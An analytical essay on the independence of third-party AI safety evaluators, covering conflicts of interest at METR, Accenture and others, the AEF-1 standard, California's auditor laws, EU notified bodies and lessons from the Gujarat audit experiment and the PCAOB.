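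Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in more established industries, and it generally asks for the market rate. It refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, and it takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These rules stop a company from buying a particular finding, but they can't remove the wish to keep a client, because the auditor's future income may depend on renewing the contract.

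This matters more when the client picks the evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. An AI company could get gentler evaluations without pressuring anyone. If it tries four evaluators and invites back the two that gave it the least trouble, its evaluations become gentler even if all four reported honestly. This selection affects unpaid evaluators as much as paid ones.

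Experts raised this concern about both Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, Reuters reported. Anthropic partly addresses it for outside reviews of its Risk Reports by requiring its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the reviewers. Legislators have mostly left the choice of reviewer to the companies. According to the AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, developers would typically select and pay their own certifiers under the main American proposals for licensed private verifiers.

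### Accenture's two jobs at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside Anthropic, through Faculty, an AI business. Anthropic funds this work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture also partners with a different part of Anthropic to promote business use of Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

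If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe in an office, Accenture's consultants would have a harder time persuading offices to adopt it. Separate teams would help, but the firm's senior executives would still have an interest in both businesses. Accenture is less dependent than a small nonprofit in one respect, because it is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client. But it has more to gain from Claude's success than a firm that only does evaluations.

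In an open letter published on the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum asked that embedded evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier companies. Accenture appears not to meet this condition. The arrangement also fits poorly with Anthropic's own criteria, which, according to Clubic, include being financially and operationally independent of the company. Anthropic said publicly that it was paying because the work was important and urgent, and that money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

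### Shares and shared donors

An evaluator who owns shares in a company loses money if a bad report lowers the share price. Apollo removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company. Koivula and Tlaie expect this conflict of interest to be common, because evaluators recruit from AI companies, whose staff usually have to wait before they can sell their shares.

Companies can also own part of an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 Goodfire became one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out this overlap in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, but notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An assessor partly owned by a rival might be too harsh, rather than too lenient as is the usual worry, or OpenAI might tell it less for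 fear of a leak.

Donors connect evaluators and companies less directly. In September 2026 the Substack author Kevin Bass alleged that METR ultimately relies on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle. Bass claimed that the money reached METR through the Good Ventures Foundation and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* described the allegation without verifying it. *Forbes* had put the Anthropic stake at no more than 0.8 per cent of the company, which could be worth over $7 billion at its May 2026 valuation.

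Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. METR's published list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. But the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds without naming their contributors, so it doesn't rule out support from either.

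Moskovitz's reply answers a charge of personal greed, but a financial tie can exist without greed. When a foundation's Anthropic shares rise, it has more to give away, so a charity that hopes for its grants has some interest in Anthropic's success. That interest is remote, because a METR report would have to change the value of a company worth nearly a trillion dollars, then the foundation's budget, and then a grant. It is hard to believe that a researcher would soften a paragraph for that reason, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report that autumn was not mild.

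Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a broader argument about the Forum's twelve member organisations. He says that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up or support evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good per dollar and have long worried about catastrophe from AI. Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some donors have given their shares away and some former employees have sold theirs, but he thinks this misses the point because his complaint is about the structure and how it looks to the public. He compares the arrangement to an environmental watchdog funded by charities tied to BP and Shell, and asks whether anyone would trust it.

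The comparison with an oil investor's charity is only partly fair. That charity would be suspect because the investor gains from lenient findings. Many donors to AI evaluators seem to give because they fear the technology, even when they also own some of it, so they may prefer alarming findings to comforting ones. They probably have the most influence over which questions evaluators ask. An evaluator funded mainly by people worried about losing control of AI will study loss of control, and may never study discrimination or fraud.

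Bak-Coleman's best argument comes from METR's own policy. Staff are told to write down each potential conflict of interest in full and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read it would trust the assessment materially less. This test is sensible, but METR's staff apply it to themselves, and people who work in a small field may no longer notice what would surprise an outsider.

### Staff who change sides

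Most experts on frontier models learned their skills at the companies that build them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Evaluators also have ties to the organisations that might check their work. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was once a founding adviser at Transluce, another evaluator.

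Some ties between auditors and AI companies are personal. METR has disclosed that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with company staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Excluding everyone who has worked at an AI company would remove many of the people who know where to look for problems.

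An auditor's possible future job at the company is more troubling than a past one. A former OpenAI engineer may feel loyal to old colleagues or bear them a grudge, but the report won't change what OpenAI has already paid them. An auditor who hopes to be hired can gain from pleasing the company. Bak-Coleman points out that, according to the disclosures in METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Since September, METR has had a conflict-of-interest policy that it says weighs "required skills and potential bias".

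### The next invitation

Evaluators that want to see unreleased models depend on the companies for continued access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. METR has stated that access to non-public models and free use of otherwise expensive AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Refusing fees does not reduce that incentive, and METR uses the free computing for its own research as well as for evaluations.

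*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) usefully classifies such gifts by whether the provider can withdraw them at will. A philanthropic grant counts as the evaluator's own for as long as it runs, while credits from an AI company count as only partly its own. In the paper's study of twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding or access to models never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the result follows partly from the definitions, since a team counts as independent only if it can carry on without a supplier's approval. But the distinction fits METR well, because no AI company can take away its $71 million, while Anthropic could end its access to Claude.

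A good contract can protect an evaluator during a review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the two sides agree on rights to systems, information and staff before work begins, so that a developer can't restrict access once the findings become worrying. It also warns that too much company control over the evaluators' notes and records could undermine their independence. But the company can still decline to hire the evaluator again. Kokotajlo's solution is a law that requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be.

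### What AEF-1 requires

Evaluators have tried to address some of these problems through AEF-1, the Forum's voluntary standard. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a first version, updated on 4 December 2025, and lists Conrad Stosz, who chairs the Forum and works at Transluce, as its first author. METR (2025) reported that its staff also contributed. The people who wrote the rules therefore know the work well, but they also had reason to write rules their own organisations could meet.

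The standard applies to one evaluation at a time. The evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally should have access to its internal workings. It also needs enough time, and enough computing power to explore and repeat tests. It must be free to decide what it tests, which methods it uses, and how it presents the results.

AEF-1 requires that the company under evaluation (the "system provider") have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator (Section 2.2). For conflicts of interest, it requires only that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation (Section 2.4). A checklist covers particular conflicts, such as equity and simultaneous employment.

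An evaluator can therefore have a serious conflict of interest and still comply with these two rules. Accenture could probably do so by disclosing its other business with Anthropic, as long as Anthropic did not control Accenture. The Forum's September letter, however, would rule the arrangement out. Disclosure still has some value, since the public knows how little time SecureBio had to test Astra because SecureBio filled in the form.

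### Bak-Coleman's objections

After Bak-Coleman's first post, in November 2026, people involved in the project contacted him and referred him to AEF-1, which he criticized in a second post on 3 December. He complains that the document runs to about 19 pages without engaging with the large literature on conflicts of interest, while the policy many medical journals use is about a page long. He also imagines a founder who gives his AI shares to his sister, starts an evaluator with money from their father's charity, and accepts a job offer from the sister's company while evaluating it. The father has also been asked to invest in that company. Bak-Coleman writes that no specific question in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

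The table compares his five main objections with the wording of the standard.

| Objection | Relevant rule | Does the wording bear it out? |
|---|---|---|
| It misses recent jobs, past consulting and job offers | Asks whether staff "simultaneously" work for the provider or a direct competitor | Yes, for this question; the general duty to disclose could still cover them |
| A competitor may control the evaluator | Bars control by "the system provider" | Yes, though the evaluator must disclose a competitor's equity stake |
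| It is lenient about family, friends and colleagues | General duty to disclose potential conflicts | Partly; the duty is broad, but no question would prompt someone to mention a sister's shares |
| It can't deal with the hope of future access | Conditions for a single evaluation | Yes |
| Donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies | General duty to disclose potential conflicts | Partly; a relevant stake could fall under the duty, but no question asks for it |

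The obvious defence of AEF-1 is the general duty, since a pending job offer is surely a potential conflict. The November assessment of Anthropic partly supports this defence, because METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment but still told readers about the job talks. A less scrupulous evaluator could give the same accurate answer without disclosing such talks.

Bak-Coleman has a better example in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among other companies. The report credits Tom Cunningham, who had left OpenAI to join METR, but its AEF-1 checklist does not mention his former job. Nothing suggests that he favoured OpenAI, but a reader who relied on the checklist would not have known to consider the possibility.

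The Forum could easily fix this. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant, and AEF-1 could ask about a similar period. A rule used by American heart associations may be even more useful. A panel member with ties to a company, or to a maker of a competing product, can discuss a treatment but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Under such a rule, the evaluator who was talking to Anthropic about a job could have explained technical evidence to colleagues but taken no part in the conclusions.

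Recusal of this kind is more effective than disclosure. A reader who learns of a conflict knows to trust the report less, but can't tell how much less, because nobody knows what the report would have contained without the conflict. Recusal also excludes fewer people than banning everyone with a connection, which matters in a small field.

Better wording wouldn't address the objection about future access, though, because a checklist covers only one evaluation and the company still decides whether there will be another.

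### The Gujarat experiment

These ties give evaluators reasons to be lenient, but they don't prove that anyone has been. The best causal evidence on the effects of such incentives comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, reports a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there with a high potential to pollute had to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

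The economists worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 plants. They used random assignment to leave about half under the old system and put the others under new rules:

1. Plants no longer chose their auditors, who received their assignments at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a price they had agreed with the plant.
3. Independent technical staff went back and repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
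4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate, judged by these re-checks.

The researchers also arranged measurements of chimney emissions at plants under the old system and compared them with the auditors' reports. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, but the true figure was 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the reported readings were just under the limit.

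Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same period reported more truthfully under the new rules, so better auditors can't fully explain the improvement.

Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Gujarat later adopted random assignment of auditors as policy.

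### How far the result applies to AI

Gujarat's reform changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Proposals for AI often include the central fund but omit the re-checks. The re-checks may have accounted for most of the effect, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of being caught could save effort by inventing the numbers.

Re-checks are also harder in AI. A second pollution inspector can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. If a second evaluator disagreed with METR about whether Anthropic's progress had doubled, nobody could be sure which was wrong. Re-checks would work better on narrow facts, such as a model's score on a fixed set of questions or whether a filter was running on a given day.

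The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish plants. More honest AI evaluations might not make companies much safer if nobody could act on them. Assigning auditors by lottery was practical in Gujarat because it had hundreds of plants and many interchangeable auditors, whereas there are only a handful of frontier AI companies and few organisations that can examine a model for hidden aims.

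METR is very different from the auditors in Gujarat, who competed for routine work from the plants they inspected. It has donors, a public reputation and a mission that a false report would damage, so a reform would probably have much less dishonesty to remove. The Gujarat experiment is a better guide to what could happen if AI audits become compulsory and commercial firms compete for them on price, because that market would resemble Gujarat's old system more than today's small group of nonprofits does.

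### Other ways to pay

Philanthropy already pays for much of the field, though Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and insufficient. It is harder to argue that it is insufficient for METR, which has raised $71 million and has still been struggling to hire enough researchers. But one well-funded organisation doesn't show that the whole field has enough money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model. Donors can also lose interest, and those who made their money in technology will often have a stake in AI.

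A pooled levy would make the companies pay without letting each choose its own assessor. Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier companies contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. By their 2025 figures, this spending ranges from $19 billion to $100 billion at the top companies, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what a large American company pays for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

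Paying assessors from a shared fund would end their financial dependence on the company they assess, but not on the industry. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to start the fund, and industry to have a say in who qualifies. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked the findings could threaten to leave. Even with a compulsory levy, the fund would be a single powerful customer, and an assessor that fell out with its managers might have no other customers.

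AI Frontiers proposes relying on insurers to assess risk instead, with a law requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. Because insurers would have to pay when something goes wrong, they would have a reason to hire strict evaluators and charge careless developers more, whereas an auditor who is too generous to a client usually keeps the client. A developer could still shop around for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would be risking its own money.

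Insurance works best for losses that are frequent enough to price and small enough to pay. If an insurer covers damage up to $1 billion, and a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the insurer's expected loss is $10 million, while society's is $1 billion. The insurer will spend far too little on finding out whether the disaster could happen, and even less if nobody could successfully sue for the harm. Koivula and Tlaie, who also want insurers to reward good assessments, acknowledge that this is difficult because AI risk is systemic and global.

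A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers can't easily cover frontier AI because they have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic risks. Mandatory insurance might create demand for independent evaluators, but insurers would need those evaluators before they could set a sensible premium.

Having a regulator assign evaluators comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. The company no longer chooses its evaluator, and if the law also gave the evaluator a right of entry, the evaluator would not need to stay on good terms with the company to be let back in. None of the other three arrangements does this by itself.

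The weakness of a government list of evaluators is that it makes them dependent on the government instead. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reported. An administration that agreed with him could leave METR off the list because of those ties or because it disliked METR's findings. There are so few qualified evaluators that excluding even one could determine who examines the next model.

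## Who accredits and supervises the auditors?

METR needs Anthropic's permission to examine Claude, but it doesn't need a licence, and no outside body routinely inspects its work. The same is true of the other frontier evaluators. Governments and standards bodies have begun to fill this gap with four kinds of credential, each of which certifies something different.

| Credential | Who grants it | What it proves | What it leaves open |
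|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A public office | The auditor has supplied the required information and is subject to the rules | Whether it is any good |
| Personal certification | A professional body | One person has passed an exam or has enough experience | Whether that person's employer is competent or independent |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | An organisation is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work | Whether a particular audit reached the right answer |
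| State licence | A public authority | The auditor may legally do the work, until the authority withdraws permission | Depends on the conditions for getting the licence |

Registration and staff certification don't guarantee that an auditor is competent. Accreditation is better evidence, but only for the work it covers. Accreditation to certify management systems, for example, doesn't show that a firm can test whether a model can help build a weapon. Brundage and colleagues want the field to create an accreditation programme for frontier auditors, with several tiers and specialty endorsements. A biology laboratory could then qualify to test for weapons risks without claiming to understand sabotage by AI agents.

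### One accreditation chain

Accreditation already exists for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems under which Anthropic obtained its certificate in January 2025. That certificate has several layers of checking above it:

1. Schellman, an American compliance firm, audited Anthropic's management system and issued the certificate.
2. Schellman has to follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems. For example, whoever decides to grant a certificate can't have been on the audit team. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for AI, including what the auditors must know about the technology and how to work out how long an audit should take.
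3. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a private American nonprofit, checks Schellman. An accreditation body reads the certifier's procedures, visits its offices and watches its auditors at work with a client. It can suspend or withdraw the accreditation.
4. Other accreditation bodies examine ANAB against a further standard, ISO/IEC 17011, about every four years. Bodies that pass recognise each other's accreditations under a worldwide arrangement, which Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over in 2026.

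The chain of oversight ends with accreditation bodies reviewing one another. Anthropic got its certificate about six months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so there was no final standard yet for what an AI certifier should know.

Countries organise accreditation differently. EU law gives each member state a single national accreditation body and bars these bodies from competing with each other. In the United States, several private bodies offer accreditation, so a certifier that finds one too strict can try another. Reviews by other accreditation bodies are supposed to stop any one body from becoming too lax.

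This system is decent at catching a certifier that sends unqualified people or rushes its audits. But each layer mostly checks whether the layer below followed its procedures, and nobody has to test Claude.

### California's auditor registry

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. AB 1405 requires them to register, and SB 813 lets the state designate some of them as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is wrong.

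From 1 January 2029, the first law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an audit of whether Anthropic follows its framework would probably count. A test of whether Claude can help someone make a pathogen probably wouldn't, because it measures the model rather than the company's controls. If that reading is right, SecureBio could continue much of its current work without registering.

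Getting onto the registry is easy. An auditor submits its contact details, a list of the laws it audits under, any certifications it holds and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It also submits its standard operating procedure, but can redact trade secrets. The procedure must name the standards the auditor uses and give the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate. The law does not tell the agency to check those claims before issuing a registration number.

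The rules that apply after registration are more demanding:

- An auditor may not take on a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a safeguard it designed for the company.
- People working on an audit may not seek or negotiate for a job with the company while it is going on.
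- Nobody may work on the audit who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the matter under audit.
- The team must collectively have the expertise that the audit requires.

California's law is stricter about job offers than AEF-1, which relies on disclosure. It would forbid an auditor on a covered audit from having the kind of job talks that one of METR's assessors had with Anthropic. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from joining the audited company for 12 months after finishing, but the final law lets them accept an offer the next day.

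Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company. The report must give the results and the evidence for them, suggest remedies where appropriate, and describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor could not examine. The auditor keeps its records for at least ten years. The bill does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state.

This secrecy weakens supervision because the agency acts on complaints, and AB 1405 does not require it to inspect audits on its own initiative. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, and it can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving the auditor written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. But a company is unlikely to complain that its auditor was too lenient, and outsiders won't have seen the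 report. The most useful complaints will probably come from the auditor's employees, whom the law protects from retaliation and from contracts that forbid them to speak up.

Licensed accountants are subject to a separate system. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them, and the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and expertise if they follow their profession's own standards. Relying on those standards makes sense for independence, where accountants have decades of rules and disciplinary cases to draw on, but it makes less sense for expertise, since a firm's experience with company accounts won't help it judge whether an AI agent is hiding its actions.

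Registration fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency expected an earlier version of the bill to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay $50,000 a year, which might be a burden for a small nonprofit but not for a large accounting firm.

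### California's designated verifiers

SB 813 went through two more ambitious versions before it passed. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*, private bodies would have certified under the 2025 version that developers exercised "heightened care", and the Attorney General could not have modified those bodies' plans. By June 2026 the bill proposed a seven-member state commission to write two sets of standards for AI systems, one for minimum compliance with the law and one for safety well beyond it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) described IVOs in that version as "super-auditors" who could judge whether a system went beyond the minimum.

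The legislature then dropped the commission and both sets of standards. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency decides which auditors qualify as IVOs. It must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The applicant proposes its own tests and methods. A company can pay an IVO at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

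The law describes independence as having "no operational or management dependence" on the company under assessment, and the agency will have to decide what that means in practice. Evaluators need permission to see unreleased models. If the agency counted this as operational dependence, it might find no qualified evaluators of frontier models, but if it ignored the need for permission, it would overlook one of the strongest pressures on evaluators.

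The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Possible grounds include conflicts of interest, misleading reports, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence or integrity. Working groups will advise on standards and criteria, and must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology better than most officials, but they will help write the rules for their employers' auditors.

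Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting at least 12 months after its designation. The report covers its standards and methods and any relevant changes in its governance or funding. An IVO may redact the report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must generally describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. These reports are about the IVO itself, so they needn't reveal what it found at any company. By contrast, Anthropic's proposal for federal regulation, which the Assembly committee quotes, would have evaluators publish a review of each developer's latest risk report.

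If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 also makes the fact of an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The audit has to follow "a standard identified under this chapter", a requirement that was easier to apply when the bill required a commission to publish standards. Now the agency only has to identify existing standards while it develops its criteria for IVOs, so a court may have to work out which of them count.

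### What the executive order changed

Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward nine days after signing the laws. The table compares the original dates with those in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Registry for AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
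| Ban on covered audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | No change |

For 13 months, auditors will be able to register but won't have to. Neither the laws nor the order sets a date for designating the first IVO. The earlier deadlines depend on the next governor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027 and could revise the order.

The order also asked for advice on tougher measures, such as placing IVOs inside frontier companies and having them verify the companies' risk assessments. The agency's recommendations, written with help from a panel of four outside experts and published in November, would make independent testing compulsory. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would license IVOs, revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise, and consider assigning auditors itself.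 Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing the month before that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed IVOs would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings.

These changes would fix most of the weaknesses in the September laws. A regulator that reads the full findings doesn't have to wait for a complaint, and an auditor assigned by the state has less reason to please the company. The recommendation to fund public computing with a surcharge on AI companies' audit fees seems less helpful. Unless the state also required a minimum depth of work, the surcharge would give companies a small extra reason to buy cheaper audits.

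The recommendations need new legislation. Becerra has promised to move quickly on it in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Illinois has already gone further in one respect, passing a law in July that requires major frontier developers to have an annual independent audit, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

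### Supporters and opponents in California

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored SB 813, and several AI safety groups supported it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that the public can't expect the industry to "grade its own homework". OpenAI also backed both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The laws require very little of OpenAI, which can still decide whether to have an audit.

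The main opponents were trade associations. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) complained that the bills "put the cart before the horse" by regulating AI auditing in one state while national and international bodies were still writing the standards. In a letter about AB 1405, BSA (2025) had also called the auditing field immature and argued that impact assessments would do more to encourage responsible AI. According to Citizen Portal, a California Chamber of Commerce witness warned that a registry without clear standards would "breed distrust".

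BSA is right that the standards are immature, and the final laws partly reflect this. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing ones where practicable. But waiting for mature standards would slow their development, since people learn what an audit should include partly by doing audits. Impact assessments are a poor substitute if companies write their own, because outsiders then have no more reason to believe the companies than before.

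The Chamber's objection is harder to answer. Auditors will have to print their registration numbers on all their advertising, but the notice that registration is not an endorsement appears on the agency's website. A customer who sees an official number may reasonably assume that the state has checked the auditor's work. Requiring auditors to print the notice next to the number would be an easy improvement.

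### Notified bodies in the EU

The EU has a much more developed system for supervising certifiers, but it mostly doesn't apply to frontier models. Under the AI Act, some high-risk systems need a certificate from a notified body, which can be public or private. An authority in each member state assesses applicants, often with help from the national accreditation body, and notifies the European Commission of those it approves. The Commission and other member states can object. A notified body can't help design or sell the systems it assesses and generally must carry liability insurance. The national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw the status of a body that stops meeting the requirements, and the Commission can investigate doubts about a body's competence.

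Few systems need such a certificate. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including hiring, education and policing, and in seven of them the developer assesses its own system. In the eighth, biometrics (such as facial recognition), the developer can also choose to do its own assessment if it fully applies the EU's harmonised technical standards. If police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority takes the notified body's place. AI inside products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices, goes through the checks for those products.

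The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Authorities and standards writers needed the time. Because of the delay, there is still little evidence from Europe on whether notified bodies are good at assessing AI.

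General-purpose models such as Claude and GPT don't need a notified body. Their developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models. The two main exceptions are for models that are similarly safe to one already assessed and for developers that looked early for a qualified evaluator but failed to find one.

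Under the Code, a qualified evaluator must have expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and good information security. It must also have agreed to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see, and be free of the developer's control when it reaches its conclusions. These criteria are sensible, but the developer decides whether an evaluator meets them. No authority keeps a list of approved evaluators or examines them in advance. The Commission's AI Office can question a developer's choice afterwards, and the Commission can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model. The EU therefore supervises these evaluators less closely than it supervises the certifiers of face-recognition systems, even when the model being evaluated might help someone build a biological weapon.

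### The UK's roadmap

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the British government considered certifying professionals, certifying the assurance process, and accrediting firms, and concluded that the field first needed agreed skills and ethics. It promised to convene professional and standards bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later lead to certification or registration for individuals. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

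This order makes sense while standards are immature, because an accreditation body needs standards to assess auditors against. But a code of ethics for individual auditors won't help much when their employer is under pressure to keep a client.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose stronger supervision. They want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that writes standards, subject to the government's final approval, and can revoke an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

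Before then, American audit firms mostly reviewed each other. In January 2002, a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy, its auditor Arthur Andersen announced that its competitor Deloitte had reviewed its work and given it a clean report. Accreditation bodies at the top of the ISO chain also review each other, though they have less money at stake than the big accounting firms did.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a private nonprofit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market, appoints its five members and approves its budget and rules. The PCAOB's money comes mainly from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, so it does not depend on the audit firms it inspects. Only firms registered with the PCAOB may audit companies listed in the United States.

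PCAOB inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. They choose audits to review, often the riskiest, then read the working papers and question the people who did the work. They look for cases in which the auditor signed off on the accounts without enough evidence, whether or not the accounts are correct. The PCAOB publishes these findings without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for a year, and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then.

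The PCAOB can punish serious violations by fining a firm, barring individuals from the profession or revoking a registration, and the SEC can review its decisions. In 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm a record $25 million after widespread cheating on internal training tests.

### Did inspections improve audits?

Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. These rates are alarming for a system more than 20 years old, but they don't describe audits in general, because inspectors deliberately pick difficult ones. The fall from 2023 to 2024 may reflect which audits they picked.

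Better evidence comes from comparing auditors who were open to inspection with auditors who weren't. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) makes this comparison, which was possible because some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect firms in their countries, even when those firms audited companies listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began.

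*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' profit announcements after the inspection regime began, which suggests that investors trusted the numbers more. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the 2002 reforms, and that they tended to be worse than those that stayed. The effect of inspections is harder to isolate in that study because the reforms changed much else at the same time.

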